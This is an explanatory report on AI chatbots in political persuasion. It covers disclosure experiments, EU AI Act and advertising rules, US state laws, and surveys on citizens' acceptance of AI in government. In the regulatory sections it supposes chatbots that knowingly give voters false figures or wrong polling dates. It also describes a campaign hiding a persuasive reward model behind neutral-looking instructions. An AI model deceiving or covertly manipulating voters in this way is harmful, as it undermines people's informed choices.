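Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran the chatbot's claims in this experiment through the same automated fact-checking as the earlier study. It rated 95.7% of 12,681 claims accurate, compared with 81% in the earlier study, and accuracy barely differed between the three groups. The checker was again an AI, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but the chatbot clearly wasn't relying mainly on falsehoods.

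The influence that remained after disclosure is therefore close to rational persuasion, at least for people who understood the disclosure, because they knew the chatbot's aim and could examine its evidence. On the account that defines manipulation as hidden influence, it no longer counts as manipulation, because the purpose wasn't hidden. The conversation was still one-sided, and people may have given too much weight to the number of facts, but both are true of plenty of open campaigning.

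The disclosure made people respond less to a chatbot whose claims were mostly accurate. Some were probably right to be cautious, since true facts can be chosen selectively. Others may have dismissed good evidence because of its source. The experiment can't separate these two groups, so a smaller shift doesn't by itself mean that people judged the policy better.

A better test would vary the chatbot's accuracy as well as the disclosure. If intent disclosure helps people evaluate claims, it should weaken false claims much more than true ones. If it only makes people suspicious, it should weaken both equally, and a public health agency with accurate advice would lose as much influence as a campaign that invents figures.

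### What disclosure costs a campaign

People who saw the intent disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and were more willing to penalize the organization behind it, for example by withholding support. The AI label had no such effect. The backlash was modest, at about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Even with full disclosure, people who started out neutral on the policy rated the methods' acceptability slightly above the middle of the scale.

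Campaigns still have a reason not to disclose. Josh Justice, who runs a conventional political texting company, told KERA News that a disclaimer makes AI texting much better ethically but "defeats the purpose of what everybody started out doing". Companies that sell AI texting say their clients prefer not to discuss it publicly. A campaign that voluntarily disclosed its chatbot's intent would lose about half of the chatbot's influence and some goodwill, while a silent rival would lose neither, so voluntary disclosure is unlikely to spread.

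### The EU's duty to identify an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page requires providers to design chatbots so that people learn, no later than their first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. It doesn't require anyone to reveal what the AI is trying to achieve.

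The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name. A political party that builds its own chatbot would be a provider, and so would a company that sells one to campaigns.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the exception for obvious cases as applying only when there is "almost no doubt left" that the other party is an AI. They rule it out for systems open to a general public that includes children, elderly people or others who may find the interaction less obvious. Under the guidelines, a campaign could not rely on the exception for such a system, even though 98% of participants in the British experiment recognized the chatbot without a label.

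If the water bond vote were in the EU, the "water measure helper" would have to identify itself as an AI. A vague word such as "assistant" wouldn't be enough, nor would a sentence in the terms and conditions. The helper would also have to say it was an AI whenever a voter asked.

It is less clear whether the system would have to name the Yes campaign. For AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks for someone, the guidelines require disclosure of "the person on whose behalf they are acting" as well as their artificial nature. The guidelines' examples include managing correspondence and negotiating contracts. Answering thousands of voters' texts for a campaign could reasonably count as managing correspondence, but a chat window on a website fits the description less well.

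That would bring sponsors within Article 50, but the article itself mentions only that people are interacting with an AI. The guidelines aren't binding, and a campaign could argue in court that they go beyond the law. The European Commission (2026) approved their content in July but postponed formal adoption until translations were ready. The page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated in November, describes them as adopted and offers them in more than 20 languages.

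The European Commission is also concerned that people will stop noticing disclosures, so it wants them to fit their context. One clear notice is usually enough, with reminders in riskier settings such as financial, legal and health advice. Voting advice isn't among the examples, though the list is open-ended.

Article 50 also requires a label on AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, including politics, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This applies only to published text, and the guidelines treat a chatbot's answer to a single user as unpublished. An unreviewed AI article about a referendum would need a label on a public website, but the same text in a private chat would fall only under the general duty to identify the AI.

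National market surveillance authorities enforce these duties, as does the Commission's AI Office for chatbots such as ChatGPT that run on their provider's own general-purpose model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. A texting start-up with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk at most €60,000, which a well-funded campaign could budget for.

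### Manipulation and elections under the AI Act

A chatbot can comply with Article 50 of the AI Act and still be illegal under Article 5, which bans some forms of manipulation. The ban applies only if all three conditions are met. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have. And the result must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

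A chatbot that claims the water bond will cut bills by 30%, knowing this is false, uses a deceptive technique and could well change votes. But the ban also requires harm, and an authority could hardly show that a yes vote was harmful without taking a side on the bond. The ban is easier to apply to a chatbot that gives one party's supporters the wrong polling date, because losing the chance to vote is a harm whatever the person's politics.

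A chatbot that hides its sponsor but gives voters accurate facts is even less likely to break Article 5. The concealment might count as deceptive, but the harm is hard to identify when the facts are accurate. Intent disclosure would help most in this case.

The AI Act also has a high-risk category for systems that are allowed but carry heavier duties. It includes AI intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote, but not tools that voters don't encounter directly, such as software that plans a canvassing route. A campaign's persuasive chatbot fits the category well. ChatGPT in ordinary use probably doesn't, because influencing votes isn't its intended purpose, even if it has that effect.

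Providers of high-risk systems must assess risks, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. None of these duties requires them to tell voters what the system is intended to do. Accuracy here means how well the system performs its intended purpose, which for a campaign's chatbot is persuasion. The logs and documents could still be very useful to an investigator.

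These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them for this category to 2 December 2027. They will not yet apply during France's presidential election, due in April 2027.

### Political advertising rules

Regulation 2024/900, on political advertising, comes closer to what the experiment supports. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr describe it, the regulation requires political advertisements to be identifiable as such and to name their sponsor. When an advertiser uses personal data to choose who sees an ad, recipients must also be told the main criteria and the logic behind the choice. People who know that a message is a political advertisement know a good deal about its intent.

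The regulation may cover some AI chatbots, although Rauchfleisch and Jungherr write that it doesn't govern them and offer it as a model for new rules. It defines political advertising broadly, as a message spread by any means on behalf of a political actor, and a text from a campaign's chatbot could fit that definition. But the rules suit a fixed advertisement much better than a conversation that differs for every voter, so a court would have to decide how they apply. National authorities supervise the regulation, with data protection authorities responsible for targeting.

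Either way, the regulation wouldn't require a campaign to show people a chatbot's instructions. Nor does it check whether an advertisement is true.

### State rules in the United States

Campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell people in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant, according to KERA News, and New Jersey may soon adopt a similar rule for election information. These rules cover disclosure that the speaker is an AI, which made no difference to persuasion in the experiments.

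A rule about the first message also has to fit how campaigns use these systems. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told KERA News that a human almost always writes and sends the opening text, and that the AI takes over when someone replies. A notice matters when the voter starts talking to the AI, so it would be better placed in the AI's own first message than in the opening text, which is sent before any AI is involved.

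Far more states regulate deepfakes, meaning synthetic images, video or audio that people could mistake for real recordings. *State AI deepfake laws face first big test in 2026 midterm elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that 31 states have election deepfake laws. These laws typically specify when campaigns must disclose their use of AI and often let candidates sue over advertisements that break the rules. A text conversation contains no fake recording, so these laws will often not cover it.

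The deepfake laws show how enforcement can work when the material is public. Oregon's secretary of state opened an investigation into Jonathan Lockwood, a former congressional candidate, over unlabelled AI videos of an opponent. Lockwood calls the law unconstitutional and attributes the complaint to another candidate. Rivals have good reason to watch each other's advertisements and report violations, but they can't see what a chatbot tells a voter in private.

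A disclaimer doesn't necessarily make a deepfake harmless either. Congressman Thomas Massie lost his Kentucky primary after a political group ran an AI-generated video of him with two Democratic congresswomen. Jenkins reports that the video carried a notice saying it was satirical and made with AI, but Massie still thinks it contributed to his defeat. A losing candidate's explanation is weak evidence, but viewers can know that a video is fake and still absorb what it implies.

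### What the rules cover and who can check

The table compares each rule with what a voter might need to know. The last column, on whether anyone can check compliance, matters as much as the others because a campaign loses little by ignoring a rule that nobody can check.

| Rule | Identity | Intent | Sponsor | Accuracy | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | Yes | No | For AI agents, on the Commission's reading | No | Any user; national authorities; the AI Office |
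| AI Act, Article 5 | No | Only if hiding it is deceptive and harmful | Only if hiding it is deceptive and harmful | Only harmful deception | National authorities, with access to conversations |
| AI Act, high-risk duties (December 2027) | No | In documents for authorities, not for voters | No | System performance, not the truth of each claim | National authorities, using documents and logs |
| Regulation 2024/900, if it covers chatbots | No | Partly, as political advertising | Yes | No | Recipients; national authorities |
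| California and North Dakota | Yes | No | Not reported | Not reported | Any recipient |
| State deepfake laws | Yes, for synthetic media | No | Varies | No | Rival candidates; state officials; courts |

Anyone can check for an identity disclosure by opening the chat. An intent disclosure is harder to check because only the campaign and its suppliers can see the chatbot's instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that an intent disclosure is reliable only if the campaign that writes it is honest, and they argue that these disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit.

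An audit would have to examine more than a chatbot's instructions. A campaign could instruct its chatbot simply to answer questions about a water bond, then use a reward model to pick the draft reply most likely to win a yes vote. The published instructions would look neutral even though the system was built to persuade. An election authority would have to ask how the campaign trained the system and chose its replies, and compare a sample of real conversations with what voters had read about the system's purpose.

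Disclosing intent also can't help with slant that nobody intended. If ChatGPT recommends two parties too often because of gaps in its training text, its developer could truthfully say that the chatbot has no political goal, and the recommendations would be just as skewed. Only tests of the answers would find that problem, and none of these rules requires such tests for a general chatbot's voting advice.

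## Do citizens accept an AI as campaigner, adviser or decision-maker?

Citizens are more willing to let an AI help politicians than to let it decide for them, though neither idea is popular. They also think worse of a campaign that contacts them through a chatbot than of one that sends a person. This disapproval doesn't seem to stop an AI's arguments from changing their minds.

### The AI as campaigner

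In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), who later ran the British disclosure experiment, studied what people think of campaigns using AI to contact them, whereas most studies of AI persuasion measure how far opinions move once a conversation has started. In February and March 2026, they surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Each participant named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then imagined hearing from a campaign on the other side of it.

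The researchers randomly varied two features of the description. The contact was either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. It either shared information and answered questions, "leaving it to you what to do with this information", or tried to change the participant's opinion with "persuasion techniques" and arguments adapted to what they said. The table shows the average effect of each feature, in points on seven-point scales.

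| Judgment | Persuading, not informing (US) | Persuading, not informing (UK) | AI, not human (US) | AI, not human (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in taking part | −0.18 (could be chance) | −0.23 | 0.02 (could be chance) | −0.03 (could be chance) |
| Threat to own freedom | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Benefit to themselves and public debate | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
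| Plan to avoid campaigns in future | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Negative view of the organization | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Attempting to persuade people mainly made them feel that their freedom was under threat. Using an AI had much less effect on that feeling, but it damaged the organization's reputation at least as much as attempting to persuade did. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think that persuasion provokes reactance, the urge to protect a freedom that someone seems to be taking away, while an AI violates an expectation about who should do the talking. In an analysis they hadn't planned, using an AI raised agreement with the statement "This kind of outreach is not how campaigns should operate" more than attempting to persuade did in both countries, which fits their explanation.

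The effect of persuasion may partly come from the wording, since few campaigners would tell voters that they use "persuasion techniques". The participants also imagined an opponent, on an issue they rated above 6 out of 7 for importance on average. They might be more relaxed about a minor issue or a campaign they support.

The researchers expected an AI that tries to persuade to be even more unpopular than the two separate effects would imply. They found no sign of this in the United States, and in the UK some results went the other way. For the perceived benefit of the contact, the two effects partly overlapped by 0.39 points, so the AI penalty was

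−0.31 − (0.39 ÷ 2) = −0.5 when the contact informed, and

−0.31 + (0.39 ÷ 2) = −0.1 when it persuaded.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch conclude that organizations using AI only to inform people may have the most to lose, and they extend this to nonpartisan tools. The extension goes beyond their evidence, because even the informing chatbot in their experiment belonged to an opposing campaign. People who used Stanford's nonpartisan AI voter guide rated it accurate and unbiased.

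The penalty also depends on people's attitudes to AI in general. In both countries, each extra point of worry about AI's risks, on a seven-point scale, added 0.2 points to AI's effect on people's plans to avoid campaigns. In the United States, that effect was 0.38 for someone with an average level of worry, so it would disappear for someone about two points less worried. In the UK, people who avoid discussing politics with those they disagree with responded relatively well to the idea of talking to a chatbot, perhaps because it feels easier than disagreeing with a person.

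### The AI as adviser

In November 2024, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara asked people in the UK and Japan how strongly they supported two uses of AI in parliament, on a scale from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"). They analysed answers from 990 British and 2,117 Japanese respondents in *Democracy by algorithm?* (2025).

| Statement | UK average | Japan average |
|---|---|---|
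| "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Almost half of the British respondents gave the lowest rating to AI that helps members of parliament (MPs), and nearly four in five gave it to AI that makes decisions in their place. These figures exclude people who answered "don't know" or skipped questions, about a quarter of the British sample, so they leave out many undecided people.

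The two statements aren't equally neutral, because the first assumes that AI would make decisions better and the second mentions robots. But the gap between them was 0.72 points in the UK and only 0.27 in Japan, so the wording probably doesn't explain all of the British resistance to AI decisions. British graduates were more supportive than other people of AI that helps MPs. Once the researchers allowed for general attitudes to AI, graduates were less supportive than others of AI that decides.

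Pickering and colleagues found no evidence that people who distrust the government are keener to replace politicians' decisions with an AI's. In the UK, trust in government had no significant relationship with support for AI decisions, and people with more trust were more supportive of AI that helps MPs. In Japan, people with more trust in government were more supportive of both. People who distrust the government may not expect it to choose or control an AI well either.

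In the UK, people on the right were somewhat more supportive of both uses. In Japan, the estimates are close to zero and not statistically significant, although Pickering and colleagues suggest that the pattern reverses there.

### Helping citizens discuss a policy

AI can also assist citizens in deliberation, an organized discussion in which they weigh up an issue together. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 German adults in February 2025. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in an online discussion, such as summarizing contributions, checking facts or translating. Three tasks, chosen at random, were attributed to AI and the other three to humans. After each description, the researchers asked people to imagine having the chance to take part, then asked, "how interested do you think you would be in doing so?"

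When a human did the task, 47.4% of answers were on the interested side of the scale, compared with 40.0% when an AI did it. The share expecting a good-quality discussion was 56.9% with a human and 47.5% with an AI. The researchers asked people who had shown little or no interest to explain why, and used an OpenAI model to sort the 761 replies. The model classified 45% as distrust or fear of AI and 13% as a preference for dealing with humans.

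This conflicts with the campaign experiment, where using an AI didn't reduce people's interest in taking part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people had so little interest in hearing from an opposing campaign that it could hardly fall further. That can't be the whole explanation, because average interest was almost as low in the German experiment (3.95 out of 7) as in the British campaign experiment (3.80). The difference in design may matter more. Each German participant read about both humans and AI, which invites a comparison, while each British participant read about only one.

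The loss of interest affects how to interpret trials of AI in deliberation. In some, participants preferred the results of an AI-assisted discussion to the human alternative. But Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that much of this research requires people to take part or gives them an incentive. A city that invited its residents to an AI-assisted discussion might get a good summary of only the views of people who are comfortable with AI.

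### Three parts of legitimacy

An AI is harder to accept as a decision-maker than as a campaigner or adviser, because a decision can bind people who disagree with it. Political scientists divide the legitimacy of decisions into three parts. Suppose a city adopts a housing plan that an AI wrote.

- **Input legitimacy** depends on whether residents had a say. They might have voted for the council that set the plan's aims, or told planners what they wanted.
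- **Throughput legitimacy** depends on the process that turned those wishes into a plan. It should be fair, and residents should be able to see how it worked and hold someone responsible.
- **Output legitimacy** depends on the result. The plan should produce the homes it promised, and residents should find it acceptable.

An AI could do well on one part and badly on another. For example, its plan might house everyone on the waiting list without giving anyone a chance to object to where the homes went.

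In April 2019, researchers tested all three parts with 572 members of a German panel of survey volunteers. Each participant read about one of three ways of dividing the European Union's annual budget: politicians decided alone, an AI decided alone, or an AI made proposals that politicians then passed. The table compares the two AI versions with politicians alone on five-point scales.

| Part of legitimacy | AI alone | AI proposes, politicians decide |
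|---|---|---|
| Input: people like me could have a say | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Throughput: the process was fair and appropriate | −0.35 | −0.07 (could be chance) |
| Output: the process will achieve the EU's goals | −0.22 | −0.08 (could be chance) |
| Output: I accept and agree with the decision | −0.35 | 0.03 (could be chance) |

The researchers had expected the AI to score higher than politicians on output, but it scored lower. Every participant saw the same chart of how the money would be spent, so people liked an identical budget less when they thought an AI had decided it alone. They did so even though the AI was described as achieving optimal results from all the available data. Letting politicians make the final decision removed most of the disadvantage, except on input, meaning how far people are given a say. Politicians scored only 1.90 out of 5 on input, and both AI versions scored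 lower.

These volunteers were better educated than the general population, and they answered more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. People who now use chatbots every day may react differently.

### Choosing sites for wind turbines

Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, adapted these measures to a more concrete decision. In the summer of 2022, they had 1,205 Germans read about how a region might choose sites for wind turbines. In one version, a citizens' council picked suitable areas. In the other, an AI proposed sites using technical and geographical data and information on local acceptance of turbines. The regional authority made the final decision in both.

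People rated the AI version 0.23 points lower on input legitimacy. The differences on throughput and output legitimacy were close to zero, and the 95% confidence intervals rule out gaps of more than about 0.2 points on these five-point scales.

The small gap on input may have little to do with AI. Lünich and colleagues compared the AI with a citizens' council, which gives residents a more visible say than ordinary German planning does. They acknowledge this and suggest that the gap might be smaller if the AI were compared with the usual procedure. They also didn't test an AI that decided alone, so the study is evidence only that citizens accept AI proposals under human control.

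Some participants also read a quotation from Robert Habeck, then Germany's economics minister, that described energy as a weapon. This tested whether a sense of national emergency would make people more willing to accept AI. The quotation made no significant difference, but Russia had invaded Ukraine that February and many participants probably already saw energy as a security matter.

People's opinion of wind power mattered far more to their satisfaction with the decision than the AI did. In an analysis that included both, each extra point of support for wind power, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.88 more points of satisfaction. Replacing the AI with the citizens' council added 0.04 points, which could be due to chance.

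### What people think democracy is for

König (2022), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, used a representative online panel in Germany to test whether AI appeals most to people with a technocratic view of democracy, who would like experts to run the country. He distinguished between AI that does routine work in public administration, AI that assists political decisions and AI that replaces politicians' decisions.

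König found that technocratic views did not explain greater acceptance of AI in politics. Acceptance was higher among people who think any form of government is fine if it gives people what they want. It was lower among those more committed to liberal democracy, which König understands as a system where people with different views compete and can keep challenging decisions. But this commitment was related to support for AI only in high-level politics, so someone can defend parliament's right to make the law without objecting to an AI that sorts benefit claims.

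Populists also appeared to oppose AI in political decisions, even though populism usually involves hostility to the political elite. This fits the British finding that distrust of the government doesn't lead people to support AI.

According to König, supporters of liberal democracy might object because an AI looks for the best way to reach a goal someone has already set, whereas much of politics is an argument about what the goals should be. An AI could find the cheapest way to build 5,000 homes in a city, but some residents may want 2,000 homes and a park, and data can't show that they are wrong. An AI could still help them by working out what each option would cost.

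### How the question changes the answer

Surveys give very different impressions of how many people want AI in government, partly because they ask about different things.

| What people were asked about | Place and year | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Having fewer members of parliament and giving the freed seats to an AI | European countries, 2021 | About half in favour |
| Letting an AI make important decisions about running the country | Europe, published 2019 | 25% somewhat or totally in favour |
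| Using AI in political decisions | Germany, published 2023 | About 15% in favour |
| "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" | UK, 2024 | Nearly 80% "do not support at all" |

In the first result, from IE University in Spain, support ranged from about 45% in Germany and the Netherlands to 65% in Spain. König warns that the question combines two proposals. A voter who is fed up with politicians might say yes because they want a smaller parliament, whatever happens to the seats. The British question doesn't propose a smaller parliament.

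People can also respond differently when asked about a concrete case. Lünich and colleagues cite the German figure of 15%, yet their German participants rated AI proposals for wind turbines about as highly as those from a citizens' council on most measures. The researchers suggest that people are more pragmatic about a specific problem than about AI in politics generally. It probably also helped that a human authority had the final say, a condition the general question doesn't include.

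A survey finding that people trust chatbots more than elected representatives would not show that they want chatbots to govern. A woman may trust a chatbot more than her MP to explain a tax change accurately and still want the MP to vote on it. In the British data from Pickering and colleagues, for example, average trust in government was low (2.85 out of 7) and people leaned towards agreeing that AI has many beneficial applications (4.29 out of 7), but average support for letting AI decide was only 1.40 out of 5.

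### Why people object to AI but still find it persuasive

People say they dislike AI in politics, yet conversations with AI change their political opinions. One possible reason is that the people who object most would refuse to talk to a chatbot outside a paid experiment. In the German deliberation study, interest fell from 47.4% to 40.0% when an AI was involved, which suggests that an AI would lose roughly 16% of its audience to such refusals.

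That is too small a loss to cancel the AI's advantage in the study of expert persuaders, where it moved opinions about 13 points and professional canvassers moved them 6.9. The canvassers would have more influence overall only if the AI lost more than

1 − (6.9 ÷ 13) = 47%

of the audience that a human would have had. This assumes that people who stay are as easy to persuade as those who leave, and that a stated interest in deliberation says something about who would answer a campaign. Neither is certain, but the losses would have to be about three times as large to change the conclusion.

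People may dislike the idea of talking to a campaign's chatbot more than they dislike doing it. The British results in the outreach experiment work out to an average acceptability of about 3.1 out of 7 among people who only imagined a persuading chatbot. In the later disclosure experiment, people who had just talked to one gave ratings of 4.5 to 4.9, even though nearly all of them knew it was an AI. The comparison is rough because the first group imagined an opponent on an issue they cared about deeply, while the second discussed a policy the researchers had chosen. The second group's ratings are also estimates for people who started out neutral.

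The most convincing explanation is that people judge the use of AI separately from what the AI tells them. A voter can think that campaigns shouldn't use chatbots and still learn something from one.

The experiments mostly fit this explanation. Participants in the EU budget study had no arguments to consider for the particular spending plan, and they rated it lower when an AI had decided it alone. In the labelling experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, people did have arguments to consider, and naming an AI as the author made no clear difference. A source matters more when people have a reason to doubt it, such as the warning of political bias that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested.

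If this is right, disapproval does little to stop a chatbot from persuading people, but it can still hurt the campaign that uses one. In the outreach experiment, using an AI lowered people's opinion of the organization by about half a point without reducing their interest in taking part. A campaign that measured only replies and changes in people's views on the issue would miss this damage.

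## What happens when voters prefer an AI's proposal to the official recommendation?

Nobody appears to have held a vote or run an experiment in which people chose between an AI's proposal and a conflicting official recommendation, so any answer is an inference from elections and experiments that are only partly similar. These suggest that a win for the AI's proposal would mostly reflect its content and how voters felt about the officials, and would be poor evidence that people want to follow an AI.

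The closest experiment to this question is in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), which asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. People rated their satisfaction 6.1 out of 10 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone, 6.9 when an AI representative interviewed them and then argued for them in a discussion with other AI agents, and 7.6 when they joined the discussion themselves. They had no official budget to compare with the AI's.

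### Three readings of one result

Suppose an AI drafts a housing plan for the city council, and residents vote 55% to 45% for it over the plan the city's planning department recommends.

Voters may prefer an AI's proposal because they agree with its content. For example, the AI's plan might put new homes beside the railway station, while the department's plan builds them on a park. Residents who want to keep the park would vote for the station plan whoever wrote it.

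Voters may have chosen the AI's proposal because they trusted the AI. A resident who finds both plans too technical might assume that an AI draws on more data than any planner, or that it has no ties to builders. That resident would have chosen the planning department's plan if it had been presented as the AI's.

Voters may also choose an AI's proposal as a way to reject the officials. If the department's last project finished four years late, some residents would vote for almost any rival plan, including one from a property developer.

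These readings lead to different expectations about the next vote. Residents who wanted to keep the park will oppose the AI's next plan if it involves building on a park, while those who trusted the AI will probably support it. Those who were angry with the department may go back to supporting it under new leadership. A real majority would probably include all three groups.

### Officials also lose votes when no AI is involved

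In March 2024, Swiss voters approved an extra monthly pension payment each year, against the advice of the government and parliament. On the same day, they followed official advice and rejected a higher retirement age. A wish for generous pensions explains both results better than distrust of officials does. Trade unions had proposed the extra payment, but few people would conclude that the Swiss wanted unions to replace the government.

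A recommendation may have influenced voters even if it lost. Given the effect that Oliver Strijbis's team found for the official booklet, the extra pension payment might have passed by a wider margin if officials had said nothing.

American voters also judge proposals separately from the people who make them. KNAU's *Arizona voters approved most GOP-backed ballot measures* (2026) reports that Arizonans approved most of the eight measures Republican lawmakers had put on the November ballot. In the same election, voters gave Democrats control of both houses of the legislature.

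Wisconsin voters didn't consistently follow either of two prominent advisers on three constitutional amendments. Isthmus' *2-1 count on constitutional referendums* (2026) reports that the League of Women Voters recommended "no" on all three and a conservative law firm supported them all. Voters approved two and rejected one, and several people said the wording confused them. An AI that had recommended "yes" on all three would have matched two of the results even if it had influenced nobody.

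In *Voters approve two measures to expand the initiative and referendum process*, Edwards lists five measures that state legislatures had proposed for the November 2026 ballots, all of which would have made citizen-led ballot measures harder to propose or pass. Voters defeated four, and the fifth was behind in the early count. They may have distrusted the lawmakers, or they may just not have wanted to give up some of their own power.

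California's voter ID measure may be a clearer case of voters rejecting a sponsor. It was losing by 58.6% to 41.4% in early results. The political scientist James Adams said in Riquelmy's *California rebukes billionaire tax, voter ID measures* that President Trump's support had doomed it. That is plausible in a Democratic state, but the result can't confirm it because Californians never voted on the same measure without Trump's support.

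Many Americans have a low opinion of their government, which gives outside proposals a chance to win support. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) cites one survey that put trust in the US government at 4%, and another in which fewer than 40% agreed that government has a positive impact on people like them. But the British and Japanese surveys by Pickering and colleagues showed that distrust of government doesn't by itself make people favour an AI.

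### An experiment that would separate the readings

Researchers could show participants the same housing plan but tell some that an AI wrote it, some that the city's planning department did, and some that independent experts did. Half of each group would also see the reasons for the plan. Everyone would then vote yes or no in a mock referendum. The results in this table are invented.

| Name on the plan | Voted yes, no reasons shown (invented) | Voted yes, reasons shown (invented) |
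|---|---|---|
| AI | 52% | 57% |
| Independent experts | 50% | 56% |
| Planning department | 41% | 50% |

The experts serve as a baseline because they are neither a machine nor a government. When no reasons are given, support is 2 points higher under the AI's name than under the experts' (52 versus 50), which measures trust in the machine. Support is 9 points lower under the department's name (41 versus 50), which measures distrust of the officials. If voters cared only about content, support would be the same under every name.

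To measure the effect of content, the researchers would also have to test the department's own plan under all three names. Suppose that, without reasons, it gets 48% under the AI's name, 46% under the experts' and 37% under the department's. The AI's plan is then 4 points more popular whichever name is on it. In a real campaign, each plan would carry its true author's name, and the difference in support would be

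The difference of 15 points (52 − 37) consists of 4 points for content, 2 for trust in the AI and 9 for distrust of the officials.

Reporters might describe this as a 15-point victory for AI, although trust in AI contributed only 2 points. The effects in this invented example add up neatly because they don't depend on each other. In reality, the name attached to a plan might matter more when voters find the plan hard to judge.

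The small effect would also be the hardest to detect. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 4.4 points. The researchers could detect the department's 9-point penalty but not the AI's 2-point advantage. To have an 80% chance of detecting that advantage, they would need about

0.5 × (2.8 ÷ 0.02)² = 9,800 people in each group.

The choice of experts could also change the conclusion. In early 2025, researchers in Finland showed 2,546 people a short description of a policy report and attributed it to the government, a university research group or a think tank. On 100-point scales, people rated the university's report 8.2 points more accurate than the government's. Compared with the government's report, they found changing policy 3 points more desirable when the report came from the university and 7.5 points less desirable when it came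 from the think tank. An AI that scored the same as the government on desirability would seem less trusted than the university and more trusted than the think tank. The experiment would need to name the experts' institution and ideally test more than one.

The Finnish researchers also tested a proposal to ban demonstrations. Its average acceptability was only 22.9 out of 100. Attributing it to university researchers instead of the government added 4.5 points, but the proposal remained unpopular.

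It's hard to predict what effect showing reasons would have. In *Critical or Compliant?* and similar studies, people judged an AI's explanation partly by whether they liked its conclusion, and they may judge government decisions the same way. *Matter of Life or Death* describes an experiment in which 1,243 Finns judged the legitimacy of a parliamentary decision on euthanasia. Their judgments depended most on whether they got the outcome they wanted. They saw the decision as more legitimate when experts and citizens had been involved, but presenting arguments for it didn't help and may have made it seem less legitimate.

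On the other hand, *Public trust in advisory mini-publics* found that people trusted a Finnish citizens' jury on climate policy more after reading its recommendations and the reasons for them. People read both together, so the reasons may not have increased their trust. The mock referendum would avoid this problem because everyone would see the plan but only half would see the reasons.

### Does the AI's name win votes?

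Evidence is mixed on whether people find an argument more convincing when they think an AI wrote it. In experiments described by Stanford University (2025), everyone read the same message arguing against their own position on an issue, and people were more receptive when they thought the writer was an AI rather than a person. But in the labelling experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, attributing the message to an AI made no clear difference.

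One possible explanation is that people suspect the motives of a human who disagrees with them, so attributing a message to an AI helps most when the message challenges their views. If so, the AI's name would help most with residents who initially preferred the department's plan. Researchers could test this in the mock referendum by asking residents what they think of each plan before showing them any names.

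### When people prefer the AI's words without knowing it

People can also prefer what an AI writes without trusting AI. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026) uses 520 answers from *Question Time*, a BBC programme on which a panel answers audience questions. Half of the panellists were politicians. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo each question and a short biography of the panellist, and told it to answer as that person in about 200 words.

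They then asked 948 British adults to rate real and imitation answers without telling them that an AI had written any. Participants rated the AI's answers as much more relevant and coherent than the real ones. They also rated them as more authentic, meaning more likely to have come from the named person, though this difference was small when they saw the two answers side by side.

The AI's answers may have seemed more relevant because the panellists often avoided the question. Herbold and colleagues examined 50 pairs of answers whose content participants had judged to be different. In 14 of them, the AI answered the question and the panellist avoided it, while the reverse happened in only two. The comparison also favoured the AI because the panellists spoke live, under pressure, and participants read the panellists' spoken answers as text.

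Participants rated how well people answered, not whether their policies were right. Voters could similarly prefer an AI's housing plan to the department's because it is easier to read. In the mock referendum, this would count as a preference for the content, because only the names on the plans change, while the wording stays the same. Researchers could separate the effect of the policy from the effect of the writing by having an AI rewrite the department's plan without changing what it would build, then testing both versions.

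Most participants said AI can't make valuable contributions to public debates. More than 90% kept their views on AI after learning which answers it had written. A voter could likewise choose the AI's housing plan and still object to asking an AI to write the next one.

### The Italian trial of citizens' proposals

A field trial in Italy comes closer to real political choices. In *Prompting Democracy*, Galasso and colleagues (2026) are studying Le Primarie delle Idee, an online platform where users write policy proposals and vote on them. From June to September 2026, the researchers randomly assigned users to write with an AI assistant or on their own, though users could choose the other method. They also randomly varied whether users saw a tag showing how each proposal was written.

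These comparisons could show whether help from an AI makes proposals more popular, and whether people respond differently when they know an AI helped. But citizens submitted all the proposals, so nobody on the platform had to choose between an AI's proposal and the government's.

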